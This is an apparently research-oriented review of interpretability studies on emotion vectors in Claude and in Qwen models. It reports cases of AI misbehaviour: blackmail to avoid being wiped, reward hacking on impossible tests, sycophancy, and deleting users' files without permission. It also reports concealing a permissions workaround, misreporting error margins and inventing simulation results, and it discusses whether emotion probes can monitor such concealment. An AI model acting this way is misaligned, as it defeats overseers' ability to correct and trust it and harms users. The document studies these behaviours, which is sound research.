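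Most of these 35 confirmations may reflect a single axis, valence (how pleasant an emotion is). How strongly a vector's scores correlate with preference depends largely on the emotion's pleasantness, as rated by Claude (r = 0.76). If a single valence direction influences the choice, any vector with a positive component along it will both correlate with preference and raise it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a causal role of valence than for separate roles of "blissful", "proud" or "hostile".

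The steering strength of 0.5 is another reason for caution. When Claude was asked to describe defrauding elderly people, steering with "blissful" at 0.3 made it call this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, Claude left out the fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from Claude misreading the activities instead of liking them more, and the researchers acknowledge that strong steering may degrade the model's perception of the input. Without steering, the "blissful" scores on the 64 activities range only from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are cosine similarities, like most scores in the paper, steering at 0.5 raises them to about 0.45, more than ten times the highest unsteered score.

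The correlation with preference was about the same throughout the model, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A probe can therefore correlate with the model's preferences in layers where steering along the same direction hardly affects its choices.

### Blackmail

In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. The emails show that the company will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and replace it with another system, that only the chief technology officer, Kyle, can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. The session begins seven minutes before the scheduled wipe. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognises that it is being tested.

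Without steering, the researchers compared six variations of the prompt, sampling 50 responses to each. The prompts that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" scores and lower "calm" scores, even before the reply began. In one transcript, the "desperate" score first rose when the model read Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret, and rose again as the model considered its options.

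The team then steered the model throughout the test. The table shows the results for one version of the scenario and for a programming task where the model could cheat.

| Steering | Blackmail (%) | Cheating on a list-summing task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| "Desperate", +0.05 | 72 | 100 |
| "Desperate", −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| "Calm", +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| "Calm", −0.05 | 66 | 100 |

Anthropic's summary gives 22% as the rate across a suite of scenarios, but the paper gives it for this scenario. If each blackmail rate comes from 50 responses, as in the comparison of prompts, chance does not plausibly explain the changes. The strength is also a tenth of that used in the preference test and closer to the natural range. On the prompts used to compare Claude with its base model, average scores for the 171 emotions ranged from −0.04 to 0.05.

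Other vectors had less predictable effects. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone can't explain the results. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model showed few moral reservations. "Angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, beyond which the rate fell. The lower rate at 0.1 did not mean the model behaved better. In one example, it told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage over Kyle. It often exposed the affair in this way when the team subtracted "calm" at a strength of 0.1, too.

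### Cheating on impossible tests

No legitimate solution can pass the programming tests. In the list-summing task, for example, the function must add up 100,000 numbers about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The test lists all have evenly spaced entries, so a formula gives the answer almost instantly. In one response generated with the "desperate" vector added, the model checked ten entries for even spacing and then applied the formula, which would give wrong sums for many other lists. Satisfying a test while defeating its purpose in this way is called reward hacking.

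Across seven such tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength for "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. Over the same range for "calm", it fell from about 65% to about 10%. The fourteen-fold increase that the paper reports for "desperate" is between two steered conditions, not between an unsteered model and a steered one.

The two ways of increasing cheating affected the text differently. When the team subtracted "calm", the model's output included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. In the published example with added "desperate", the model's reasoning was composed and methodical as it cheated, so reading it would not have revealed the intervention.

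In a separate test, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with users who are wrong, and subtracting them made it harsher. When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude without steering politely explained why coincidences seem meaningful. With "loving" added at a strength of +0.1, it suggested that the user paint joy and healing instead of fearing their gift.

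### What steering establishes

Adding these vectors can change what Claude does, including in tasks that do not mention emotions. This is evidence of sufficiency, in the sense used for activation patching. It does not show whether the 22% of unsteered responses that contain blackmail depend on the "desperate" direction. That is plausible, because the prompts that lead to more blackmail also have higher natural scores, but something else about those prompts, such as a more urgent threat, could raise both the scores and the blackmail rate.

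Negative steering reduced blackmail to zero, but this doesn't show that the desperation direction is necessary for blackmail. Negative steering subtracts the same amount from every activation, regardless of how much of the direction was present, so it can push the model far past the absence of desperation. A better test would be to ablate the direction, which removes only the part that is present, and see whether the 22% blackmail rate falls.

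Alternatively, any disturbance of this size might change the blackmail rate. The paper does not report steering with random directions of the same length. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) includes this control in models that process images as well as text. Emotion vectors derived from images raised the probability of the matching emotion word and generally lowered the probability of the other emotion words. Random directions of equal length did not have this effect. This supports the method in general, but choosing an emotion word is a much simpler behaviour than blackmail.

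The results for Claude contain some indirect evidence on this point. Blackmail requires the model to connect several emails and form a plan, so a disturbance could easily prevent it. This could explain the reductions with "happy", "sad" and "calm". The increases are harder to explain this way, particularly since adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects.

The researchers also steered with directions for concealed emotions, computed in a similar way from dialogues. One of these directions is active when someone says "I am not angry" in a situation that would make most people angry. Steering with them had modest or insignificant effects on blackmail, so not every direction from emotional text produces the large changes seen with "desperate".

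Steering also cannot show that a direction represents only the named emotion. The "desperate" vector could combine desperation with urgency, a threat or a lack of good options, any of which might make the model more likely to blackmail. Or the vector might track a kind of situation rather than an emotion. It is named after the word in the story prompt, and the experiments with Alex would have given the same percentages under a different name.

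### Functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", which they define as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans" who are under the influence of an emotion, where abstract representations of emotion concepts produce the patterns. They say that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience and may work quite differently from human emotions.

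The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* compares this use of the word "emotion" to the use of "memory" for computers. People say a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, without supposing that it experiences anything. The essay suggests that a word other than "emotion" would prevent confusion, but finds no good alternative. In one example, Claude's "desperate" score rose during a programming session when the model registered how much of its token budget it had used. The essay treats this rise as the cause of Claude's decision to be efficient, but the researchers only measured the score there and did not change it, so the evidence doesn't show that it was the cause.

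In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the term "emotion" even in its functional sense. They argue that emotions have two functions: interpreting a situation in light of a person's concerns, and reorganising processing in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions about threats. They find partial evidence in Claude for the first function. For the second, they say the vectors alter the output as any other feature of the context might. They conclude that the vectors are more likely to be semantic representations of emotion concepts than functional states.

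They also think that one consistent vector per emotion fits poorly with neuroscience, where brain activity varies considerably between instances of the same emotion. But the extraction method averages activations over 1,200 stories, so it produces one vector per emotion however much the activations vary from story to story. An "afraid" vector is therefore not evidence that fear has a uniform signature in Claude.

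Their argument about reorganised processing depends partly on the claim that Claude's computation has a fixed structure, with no narrowing of attention. The sequence of layers is fixed, but each layer calculates its attention weights from the activations it receives, so adding the "afraid" vector at one layer can change which earlier tokens the later layers draw on. Researchers could test whether this directs more attention to threats by steering with "afraid" and comparing the attention to threatening and harmless words in the same text.

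## Does the desperation vector track an emotion or a situation?

Five days after publishing the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic released a system card, a report of safety and capability tests, for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The *System Card* (2026) applies emotion vectors, extracted in the same way, to transcripts in which early versions of the model failed at tasks, cheated or did damage. The results led to a dispute over what the vectors measure.

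### An unprovable inequality

In the transcript at the centre of the dispute, the model had to prove an algebraic inequality that has no proof. It soon noticed that the problem was underspecified, but tried anyway. The "desperate" score rose steadily and stayed high while the model wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck" and said it was giving up but kept going. The score dropped when the model settled on the shortcut of setting the free variables to zero, which makes the problem trivial. The model reworked this version 56 times, and the score spiked again when the model briefly doubted that the shortcut would work. Towards the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

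In a second transcript, a tool the model needed to answer a simple question returned no output. "Frustrated" peaked during the first dozen or so attempts, "desperate" rose gradually over 847 attempts, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology.

Anthropic concludes that some undesirable behaviour may be "downstream of representations of negative affect". Nobody steered the model in these two transcripts, so they show only that scores and behaviour changed together. The model's own words may also explain part of the scores. In the second transcript, it wrote the code comment "This is getting desperate", and a "desperate" vector should respond to that phrase no matter who wrote it.

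### Two hypotheses

The same month, the cosmologist Hiranya Peiris argued in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) that the published results fit two hypotheses. The first is that the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. The second is that the model represents the kind of situation it is in and continues in a way that suits it, while the emotion vectors pick up only the part of that representation that people would describe in emotional terms.

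She argues that choosing a human emotion, collecting stories about it and averaging the activations recovers whatever in the model correlates with that label. The model may organise its activations around features of situations, such as how severe the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, how many actions remain and whether they can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a model trained on their writing would associate running out of options with desperation. A vector computed from stories about desperate people would then partly align with the model's feature for having few options left. It would score high when the model runs out of options, and adding it would push the model towards what characters do when they have few options. The emotion and situation hypotheses therefore both predict most of the reported results.

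Peiris adds that emotion vectors cannot detect anything perpendicular to all 171 of them. If the model represents concealment along such a direction, a monitor that relies on emotion vectors will miss it.

### Why a new label does not help

To see how far this argument applies, suppose a model had one number for how few options a character has and another for the character's desperation. The last column gives each character's score on v, the direction researchers would get by comparing the first row with the last.

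| Character | Few options | Desperation | Score on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornered and desperate | 6 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Cornered but composed | 6 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Desperate with options left | 0 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Composed with options left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the first and last rows is (6, 4), so v is about (0.83, 0.55). Researchers would call this the desperation vector, yet a composed but cornered character scores more than twice as high on it as a desperate character with options. Steering along v raises both numbers, so it would increase blackmail whether blackmail depended only on the first number or only on the second.

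Renaming v the "cornered" vector would not resolve the ambiguity. Researchers who looked for a direction for shrinking options by comparing cornered characters with free ones would collect mostly the same stories and get the same (6, 4). Peiris's situational directions therefore have the same problem as the emotion vectors. Adding more stories from the first and last rows would not help, because they don't show how much of (6, 4) comes from the emotion and how much from the situation.

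The middle rows separate the emotion from the situation. Subtracting the second row from the first gives (0, 4), the part due to desperation, and subtracting the third from the first gives (6, 0), the part due to the situation. Researchers could then steer with each part separately and see which one changes the behaviour. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* makes a start on this separation by guiding a model to express different emotions on input texts without emotion words. That holds the described events fixed, but the directions it finds may concern how to write in an emotional tone rather than what drives a decision to cheat.

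### Relaxed and destructive

Peiris's best evidence comes from another part of the system card. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which the model took a destructive step without permission, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. The researchers cut each transcript just before that step and let the model continue from there many times while steering it with various vectors.

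| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| "Peaceful", "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| "Perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical" (personality traits) | More | Fewer |

Unsteered transcripts showed the same pattern. Vectors for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones in similar transcripts, and vectors for negative emotions and careful traits were less active.

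These results complicate the idea that making models calmer makes them safer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding the "calm" vector reduced blackmail and cheating, while here "peaceful" and "relaxed" made damage more likely. The evidence on frustration is also mixed. Its vector is active during the repeated failures that sometimes precede cheating, but adding it made the model more careful with other people's files.

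Anthropic's explanation is that negative emotional states make the model stop and ruminate, as they do people, while positive ones make it act. Peiris argues that a single situational mechanism explains the results better. Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism a trait, yet both vectors have the same effect, which makes sense if both shift the model towards a situation that calls for care. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by removing the part the two vectors share and steering again.

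The conflict with the desperation results is a problem only for the claim that unpleasant emotions always make misbehaviour more likely, or always make it less likely. Human emotions have no such uniform effect. Anxiety may lead a surgeon to make a check that a relaxed one would skip, but it may also ruin a student's exam. Peiris objects that choosing a different emotion for each kind of misbehaviour makes the emotional hypothesis hard to falsify. But she also chooses a different situation for each kind, even though she calls all three "completing the pattern". She explains the cheating by an agent with narrowing options, the destruction by a capable agent with a clear path, and the concealment by an agent managing a known violation.

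### Composed cheating and a satisfied wrong answer

Two of her other arguments are weaker. The first concerns the earlier steering experiments, in which adding the "desperate" vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more while its text stayed calm. Peiris says that if desperation were the cause, amplifying it should produce visibly desperate behaviour. But desperation can make people cheat while they stay outwardly calm, and an internal state can affect a choice without affecting the tone of the text. Her objection would also count against her own hypothesis, since a model pushed towards "few options left" might be expected to write about having few options. Later in the paper she describes the result as a change in tone without a change in behaviour, which is the reverse of what happened.

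The steering results also rule out one version of the situational hypothesis. Peiris writes that the desperation signal and the cheating both follow from the situation and that neither causes the other. This can't be right for the vector as a whole, because adding it increased cheating while the task stayed the same. Her description of the vector as a proxy fits the results better, because it allows the vector to affect cheating through the part that overlaps with the situation, as v does in the example.

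In the second argument, Peiris finds the high "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores for the wrong proof anomalous under the emotional hypothesis, because the model had achieved nothing. But satisfaction depends on what someone believes they have achieved, and mathematicians are often pleased with proofs that later turn out to be wrong. The scores would be puzzling only if the model also represented the proof as wrong at that point, and the published analysis of this transcript doesn't show whether it did.

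Another finding supports her more general point that the vectors' names can be misleading. Anthropic had four models choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and measured the vectors just before each model began a task. Across the models, preferred tasks had higher arousal scores (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43), but the correlations with valence ranged only from −0.14 to 0.22. In Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the vectors most strongly associated with preferred tasks. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of engagement rather than pleasure, and it seems unlikely to indicate rage.

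When the researchers asked Mythos Preview which tasks were most helpful, its choices had their highest positive correlation with the "desperate" vector (0.48), probably because people in desperate circumstances most need help. A high "desperate" score can therefore come from a user's predicament and does not necessarily mean that the model is about to do anything extreme.

However, sparse autoencoders also find emotion-like representations, and they learn their features without anyone specifying the concepts beforehand. Researchers name the features afterwards. In one training episode, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool for it, so it emptied them instead. A feature that Anthropic describes as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered doing this. The model therefore seems to have learned something close to an emotion concept that is active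 during its own questionable actions. But the feature may track wrongdoing rather than guilt, since the two occur together in most texts.

Another feature, for unsafe and risky code, suggests that the model may not represent situation and emotion separately at all. Strongly amplifying this feature made the model refuse to continue a risky search for credentials, although one might expect the opposite. Anthropic attributes this to the feature combining the idea of the risky act with a negative connotation, which leads to refusal at high strength. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represent unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" the most similar.

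### If desperation includes being cornered

The two hypotheses may also be less distinct than they seem. According to appraisal theories in psychology, emotions arise from how people evaluate their situation, for example whether it blocks something they want and whether they can do anything about it. On this view, being desperate largely means judging that an important goal is moving out of reach and that few options remain. Several of Peiris's situational features, such as the severity of constraints and the number of actions remaining, closely resemble these evaluations.

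This also limits what the table's third row can show. A person who is desperate despite having options usually doesn't see them. Researchers can vary the person's actual options independently of the emotion, but if the theory is right, they can't do the same with the options the person sees.

The emotional hypothesis is strongest when it treats the emotion as the link between situation and behaviour. Adolphs and Andler, in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, defend an approach that treats emotions as central states with causal connections, whether or not anyone feels them. On this approach, the situation causes the emotion, which in turn affects behaviour. Both can then drive the behaviour, just as both a lack of food and hunger can explain why an animal searches a bin. The order of scores in the transcript with the broken tool fits this view, with frustration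 appearing when the goal was first blocked and desperation appearing as the remaining attempts became stranger, though this is only one transcript.

Psychologists disagree about the same question in humans. *Author Reply (2026)* defends a theory that explains most of what people call emotions as cycles of pursuing goals. Critics resist the theory's conclusion that science could do without the category of emotion.

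Some differences between the hypotheses can still be tested. A nearly finished sudoku leaves few possible moves, but it should not produce desperation because nothing is at stake. If the "desperate" score rose as much on such puzzles as on the unprovable inequality, the vector would be tracking constraints alone. Emotions also affect unrelated matters, as when money worries make someone snap at a child. Researchers could give a model an impossible task and then an unrelated decision, and test whether the task changes the decision through the "desperate" direction. The findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that any such effect would be limited, because its vectors mostly followed whatever was relevant at that point in the text.

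### The proposed test

Peiris proposes applying both emotion vectors and sparse autoencoder features to the same episodes. The system card describes two cases in which early versions of Mythos Preview covered up what they had done. In one, the model got around a limit on its permissions and made the workaround erase itself. In the other, it accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, submitted it, and reported a wider margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active in both cases, but Anthropic reports no emotion scores for either.

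If the emotion scores stayed flat while the concealment features were active, Peiris would conclude that the emotion vectors don't capture what matters for safety. In the first case, if the situational hypothesis is right, she expects the emotion scores to rise during the workaround, when another tool described the model's state as excited, and to be flat during the cover-up. If the emotional hypothesis is right, she expects raised scores throughout. She also suggests the reverse comparison, which would check whether the features for cheating become active before "desperate" rises in the failed proof.

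The first comparison would help decide whether emotion vectors can serve as an alarm, but it would not separate the hypotheses well. Stories about people who cover up wrongdoing are full of fear and guilt, so the situational hypothesis gives at least as much reason to expect high scores as flat ones. Someone who believes in functional emotions also doesn't have to think that every deception involves one, since people sometimes deceive calmly. The reverse comparison has a similar weakness. If a cheating feature became active first, that might show that the model had already thought of the shortcut, but desperation could still affect whether the model took it.

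Peiris also suggests calculating how similar the concealment features are to the emotion vectors. For the risky-code feature, the highest cosine similarity was 0.13. But a feature can have a low similarity to every vector and still lie in the space they span. For example, an equal mix of 100 perpendicular vectors lies entirely in their span but has a cosine of 0.1 with each. A better measure is the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the space spanned by all the emotion vectors. This share also needs to be compared with the share for a random direction. The 171 vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions. In a 10,000-dimensional space, 170 dimensions would contain 1.7% of a random direction's squared length on average.

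### What later system cards report

The published result closest to this test is in Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. During most of the later stages of training, the company ran probes for emotions, dishonesty and other concerns on every transcript. It then examined the most concerning transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into short text descriptions.

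In one flagged transcript, the model cheated by using a finished solution it found in the project's history, then gave a misleading account by presenting the result without mentioning the source. The probe for "feeling bored" flagged this transcript, which the researchers had not expected. The descriptions at that point referred to reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice. An emotion probe can therefore be active during concealment, though someone watching only for desperation might have missed this case.

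The example can't show how often emotion probe scores fail to rise during concealment, because the researchers found it through a high probe score. Their second tool also differed from the one Peiris proposed, and they warn that it can invent details.

In the same system card, the researchers report signs that the model was aware of how its training tasks would be graded, which they found using both the natural language autoencoder and probes built from pairs of prompts. They could not measure this awareness with sparse autoencoder features, either because the sparse autoencoder had not learned suitable ones or because their method of interpreting features was inadequate. So if concealment features did not activate in an episode, that would be weak evidence that the model represented no concealment.

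By September, Anthropic's published analysis of model internals had moved further from emotion vectors. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses only natural language autoencoders for that analysis. In one case, the model reported the results of a simulation it had never run, and the autoencoders' descriptions indicated that it represented the results as invented. There are no emotion scores for this case to compare with those descriptions.

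## Removing emotion directions from a sentiment classifier

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors changed its behaviour but did not show whether the model depends on those directions without steering. Removing a direction tests this more directly. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) removed emotion directions from two small open models and measured how much worse the models became at judging whether a text was positive or negative.

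The experiment depends on a distinction between information that is decodable and information that the model uses. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations, and the model uses the property if its output depends on it. A probe can therefore detect a property that the model doesn't use.

### Eight emotions from Reddit comments

Khan and colleagues took 7,417 comments from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people have labelled with emotions. Each comment had one of eight labels: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear or disgust. They ran the comments through the 0.5B and 3B instruct versions of Qwen2.5, averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each comment, and computed

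vₑ = μₑ − (average of the other seven emotions' means).

This is the Claude study's method before its clean-up step, except for the vectors' length. The eight vectors sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. The group chose layer 14 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger one based on how well the directions identified emotions, without looking at sentiment.

They also made a "denoised" version with the same clean-up step, which here removed only the main axis of variation among neutral comments. In both models, that axis accounted for more than 99% of the variance at the chosen layer. Removing it raised the 0.5B model's AUROC for recognising emotions, averaged across layers, from 0.616 to 0.883. In steering, the raw direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions moved the model's preference for "positive" less than the strongest of 50 random directions did, while the denoised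 direction moved it more than any of them.

### Sentiment from emotion scores

To test whether sentiment is decodable, the researchers trained a logistic probe to predict whether a text was positive or negative using only its scores on the eight directions. For comparison, they trained probes on scores from random seven-dimensional spaces and on the full activation. The table gives results for tweets.

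| Input to the probe | 0.5B accuracy (%) | 0.5B AUROC | 3B accuracy (%) | 3B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight emotion scores | 88.66 | 0.958 | 90.70 | 0.961 |
| Random directions | 53.11 | 0.740 | 54.22 | 0.753 |
| Full activation | 91.70 | 0.974 | 93.46 | 0.982 |

Sentiment can be predicted from the eight emotion scores nearly as well as from the full activation, which has 896 numbers in the smaller model and 2,048 in the larger. The random probes' AUROC of about 0.75 is well above chance, even though their accuracy makes them look useless. They probably rank the tweets fairly well but put the boundary between positive and negative in the wrong place. On film reviews, the emotion scores were less informative, with accuracies of 81.88% and 79.13%.

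Denoising greatly improved emotion recognition but did not consistently help these probes. This is probably because a trained probe can combine the eight scores so that a component they all share cancels out.

### Erasing a property from BERT

Researchers had previously removed directions to distinguish the information a probe can decode from the information a model uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how accurately BERT could still predict words, compared with about 94% before any removal.

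| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
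| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removing them.

The result for phrases applies to the end of the network, in a version of the task where the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word and removed the information from earlier layers, phrase boundaries mattered most around layers 5 to 7. A model can therefore use a property in one layer, and the property can remain decodable in a later layer where it is no longer used.

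Removing 738 of 768 directions also destroys much besides grammar. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its output stage. Accuracy for grammatical relations recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had taken other information too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, 2025) repeated three of the tests, and in two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. They then removed only one direction per label, computed from class averages much as Khan and colleagues later did. For the 45 parts of speech, this reduced word accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%.

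### A sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a single sentiment direction using template film reviews with adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible". Five methods, including the difference of means and a logistic probe, gave similar directions in GPT-2. Their main removal test used Pythia-2.8B. For this test, they searched for the direction that best reversed the model's answer when they swapped activations along it between a positive and a negative review.

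Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at every token and layer while the model classified real film reviews. They had kept only reviews that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62%, which is a loss of 76% of the model's margin above chance (38 of 50 points). Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. They concluded that the model gathers the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation and reads it from there.

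Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, derived a similar direction from stories about eight emotions and a neutral category, taking the main axis along which the nine average activations differ. Removing it reduced accuracy on film reviews by 5.5 points in a Llama model and by 15.8 and 37.2 points in two Qwen models, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 0.88 points on average. However, Radwan measured the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intact activations, whereas Khan and colleagues measured the model's own choice between "positive" and "negative". Radwan's result therefore shows that the classifier depended on the direction, but the model itself may not depend on it.

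### Why seven random directions are too weak a control

Khan and colleagues changed each activation h by

h′ = h − βQQᵀh.

The columns of Q are seven perpendicular unit vectors that span the emotion space, so QQᵀh is the part of h inside that space. β is the fraction of this part to remove, so β = 1 removes all of it. The removal was done at one layer, for every token of the text being classified.

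Removing the emotion directions with β = 1 lowered accuracy on 600 tweets by 9.33 points in the 0.5B model and 9.67 points in the 3B model. Removing seven random directions lowered it by 0.78 and 0.46 points. The two removals have the same rank (the number of independent directions removed), but they change the activations by different amounts.

A random seven-dimensional space contains on average 7/896, or 0.78%, of the squared length of an activation in the smaller model, and 7/2,048, or 0.34%, in the larger. The emotion directions come from real activations, so they tend to lie where activations are large. Removing them took away 4.66% of the squared length in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger, about 6 and 23 times as much as the random removals. This larger change to the activations might cause some of the extra damage, regardless of what the directions represent.

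The random controls of Elazar, Tigges and Radwan have the same weakness. Radwan's random vectors have the same length as the emotion direction, which does not help because the effect of removing a vector depends on how much of the activation lies along it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own control. *DecodeShare* (2026) avoids it by matching the size of the changes, as Khan and colleagues do.

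### Matching the size of the change

Suppose a model had four numbers per token and one token's activation was (8, 4, 4, 2). Its squared length would be 64 + 16 + 16 + 4 = 100. Let the emotion direction be the second number and the random direction the fourth.

| Removal | Activation afterwards | Squared length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| All of the random part | (8, 4, 4, 0) | 4, or 4% of the total |
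| All of the emotion part | (8, 0, 4, 2) | 16, or 16% |
| Half of the emotion part | (8, 2, 4, 2) | 4, or 4% |

By this measure, removing the whole emotion part changes the activation four times as much as removing the whole random part. The change grows with the square of β, so removing the emotion part with β = √(4/16) = 0.5 changes the activation as much as removing the whole random part.

Khan and colleagues did the same for whole texts. For each text, they removed a random seven-dimensional space completely and averaged the relative change over the text's tokens. They then searched for the β at which removing the emotion space gave the same average change, and compared the model's answers after the two removals. They repeated this with 50 random spaces. The excess loss is how much more accuracy the model lost with the emotion space removed than with a random space removed.

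| Texts | Model | Accuracy before (%) | After random removal | After matched emotion removal | Excess loss (points) | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.5B | 87.17 | 86.39 | 84.00 | 2.39 | 0.002 |
| Tweets | 3B | 87.50 | 87.04 | 85.94 | 1.10 | 0.042 |
| Film reviews | 0.5B | 90.00 | 89.81 | 89.15 | 0.66 | 0.298 |
| Film reviews | 3B | 81.67 | 81.70 | 81.14 | 0.57 | 0.110 |

The p-values are adjusted for eight tests, the four in the table and four with the denoised directions. All four tests on tweets remain significant at the 5% level, but none of the tests on film reviews do.

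The result for the 3B model on tweets is fragile. An excess of 1.10 points is about seven tweets out of 600, and a second method of correcting for the eight tests gives an interval from −0.25 to 2.31, which includes zero. The researchers had also looked at these tweets in earlier analyses, so they call the results exploratory. For film reviews, the intervals are too wide to rule out an effect of about one point.

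### Most of the emotion part stays in

The matched test is fairer, but it removes much less. Judging from the average changes, β must have been around √(0.77/4.66) ≈ 0.41 in the 0.5B model and √(0.35/8.10) ≈ 0.21 in the 3B model, so the smaller model kept about 59% of the emotion part and the larger about 79%. A new probe could still read this weakened signal and would probably recover sentiment almost as well as before. The matched test shows whether the model is more sensitive to changes in these directions than to changes in random ones, but not whether it could classify sentiment without them.

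For the same reason, the smaller excess loss in the 3B model does not show that it depends less on the emotion directions. The removal took out about a fifth of the emotion part in the 3B model and about two-fifths in the 0.5B model. When the researchers removed everything, the two models lost about the same amount of accuracy.

They could also have matched the size of the changes by removing more random directions. About 42 random directions in the 0.5B model, or 166 in the 3B model, would contain as much of the activation as the whole emotion space. If removing those lowered the classifier's score by much less than 9 points, the size of the change could not explain the drop from removing the whole emotion space.

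### What a small loss can hide

Jiang's *Refit the Probe* gives a minimal example of redundancy. Suppose the activation stores the same answer twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing the first copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the answer from the second just as accurately. If the model also reads the second copy, removing the first does not hurt its performance, even though the model needs the information.

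Jiang found something similar in small networks trained to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and to combine a series of permutations. Removing one probe direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing directions until probes failed, or until 100 of the 128 were gone, eliminated 78–98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. Jiang recommends training a new probe after every removal to check that the information is gone. Khan and colleagues report no such check. Their emotion space contains 57–59% of the squared length of a sentiment direction computed from labelled tweets, so a substantial part of that direction remains even after the emotion space is completely removed.

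They also leave the emotion directions in place at the tokens that follow the text in the prompt. By layer 14 or 18, attention may already have copied the sentiment to those tokens, much as it did to the commas in Pythia, and the model could then use them to answer.

Later layers can also compensate for a removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled single layers of a 7B model as it recalled facts. When they disabled an attention layer in the middle of the network, a later one often took over part of its role, and other layers suppressed the answer less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score for the model's preferred token. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers of BERT can recover the removed information itself. After they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only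 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

More recently, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. One of the five was Qwen2, the predecessor of the models here. When the researchers doubled the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something similar. They warn that such a large change puts the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that the second effect may have a separate cause. If Qwen2.5 behaves the same way, the layers after 14 or 18 could undo some of what Khan and colleagues did.

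### What a large loss can hide

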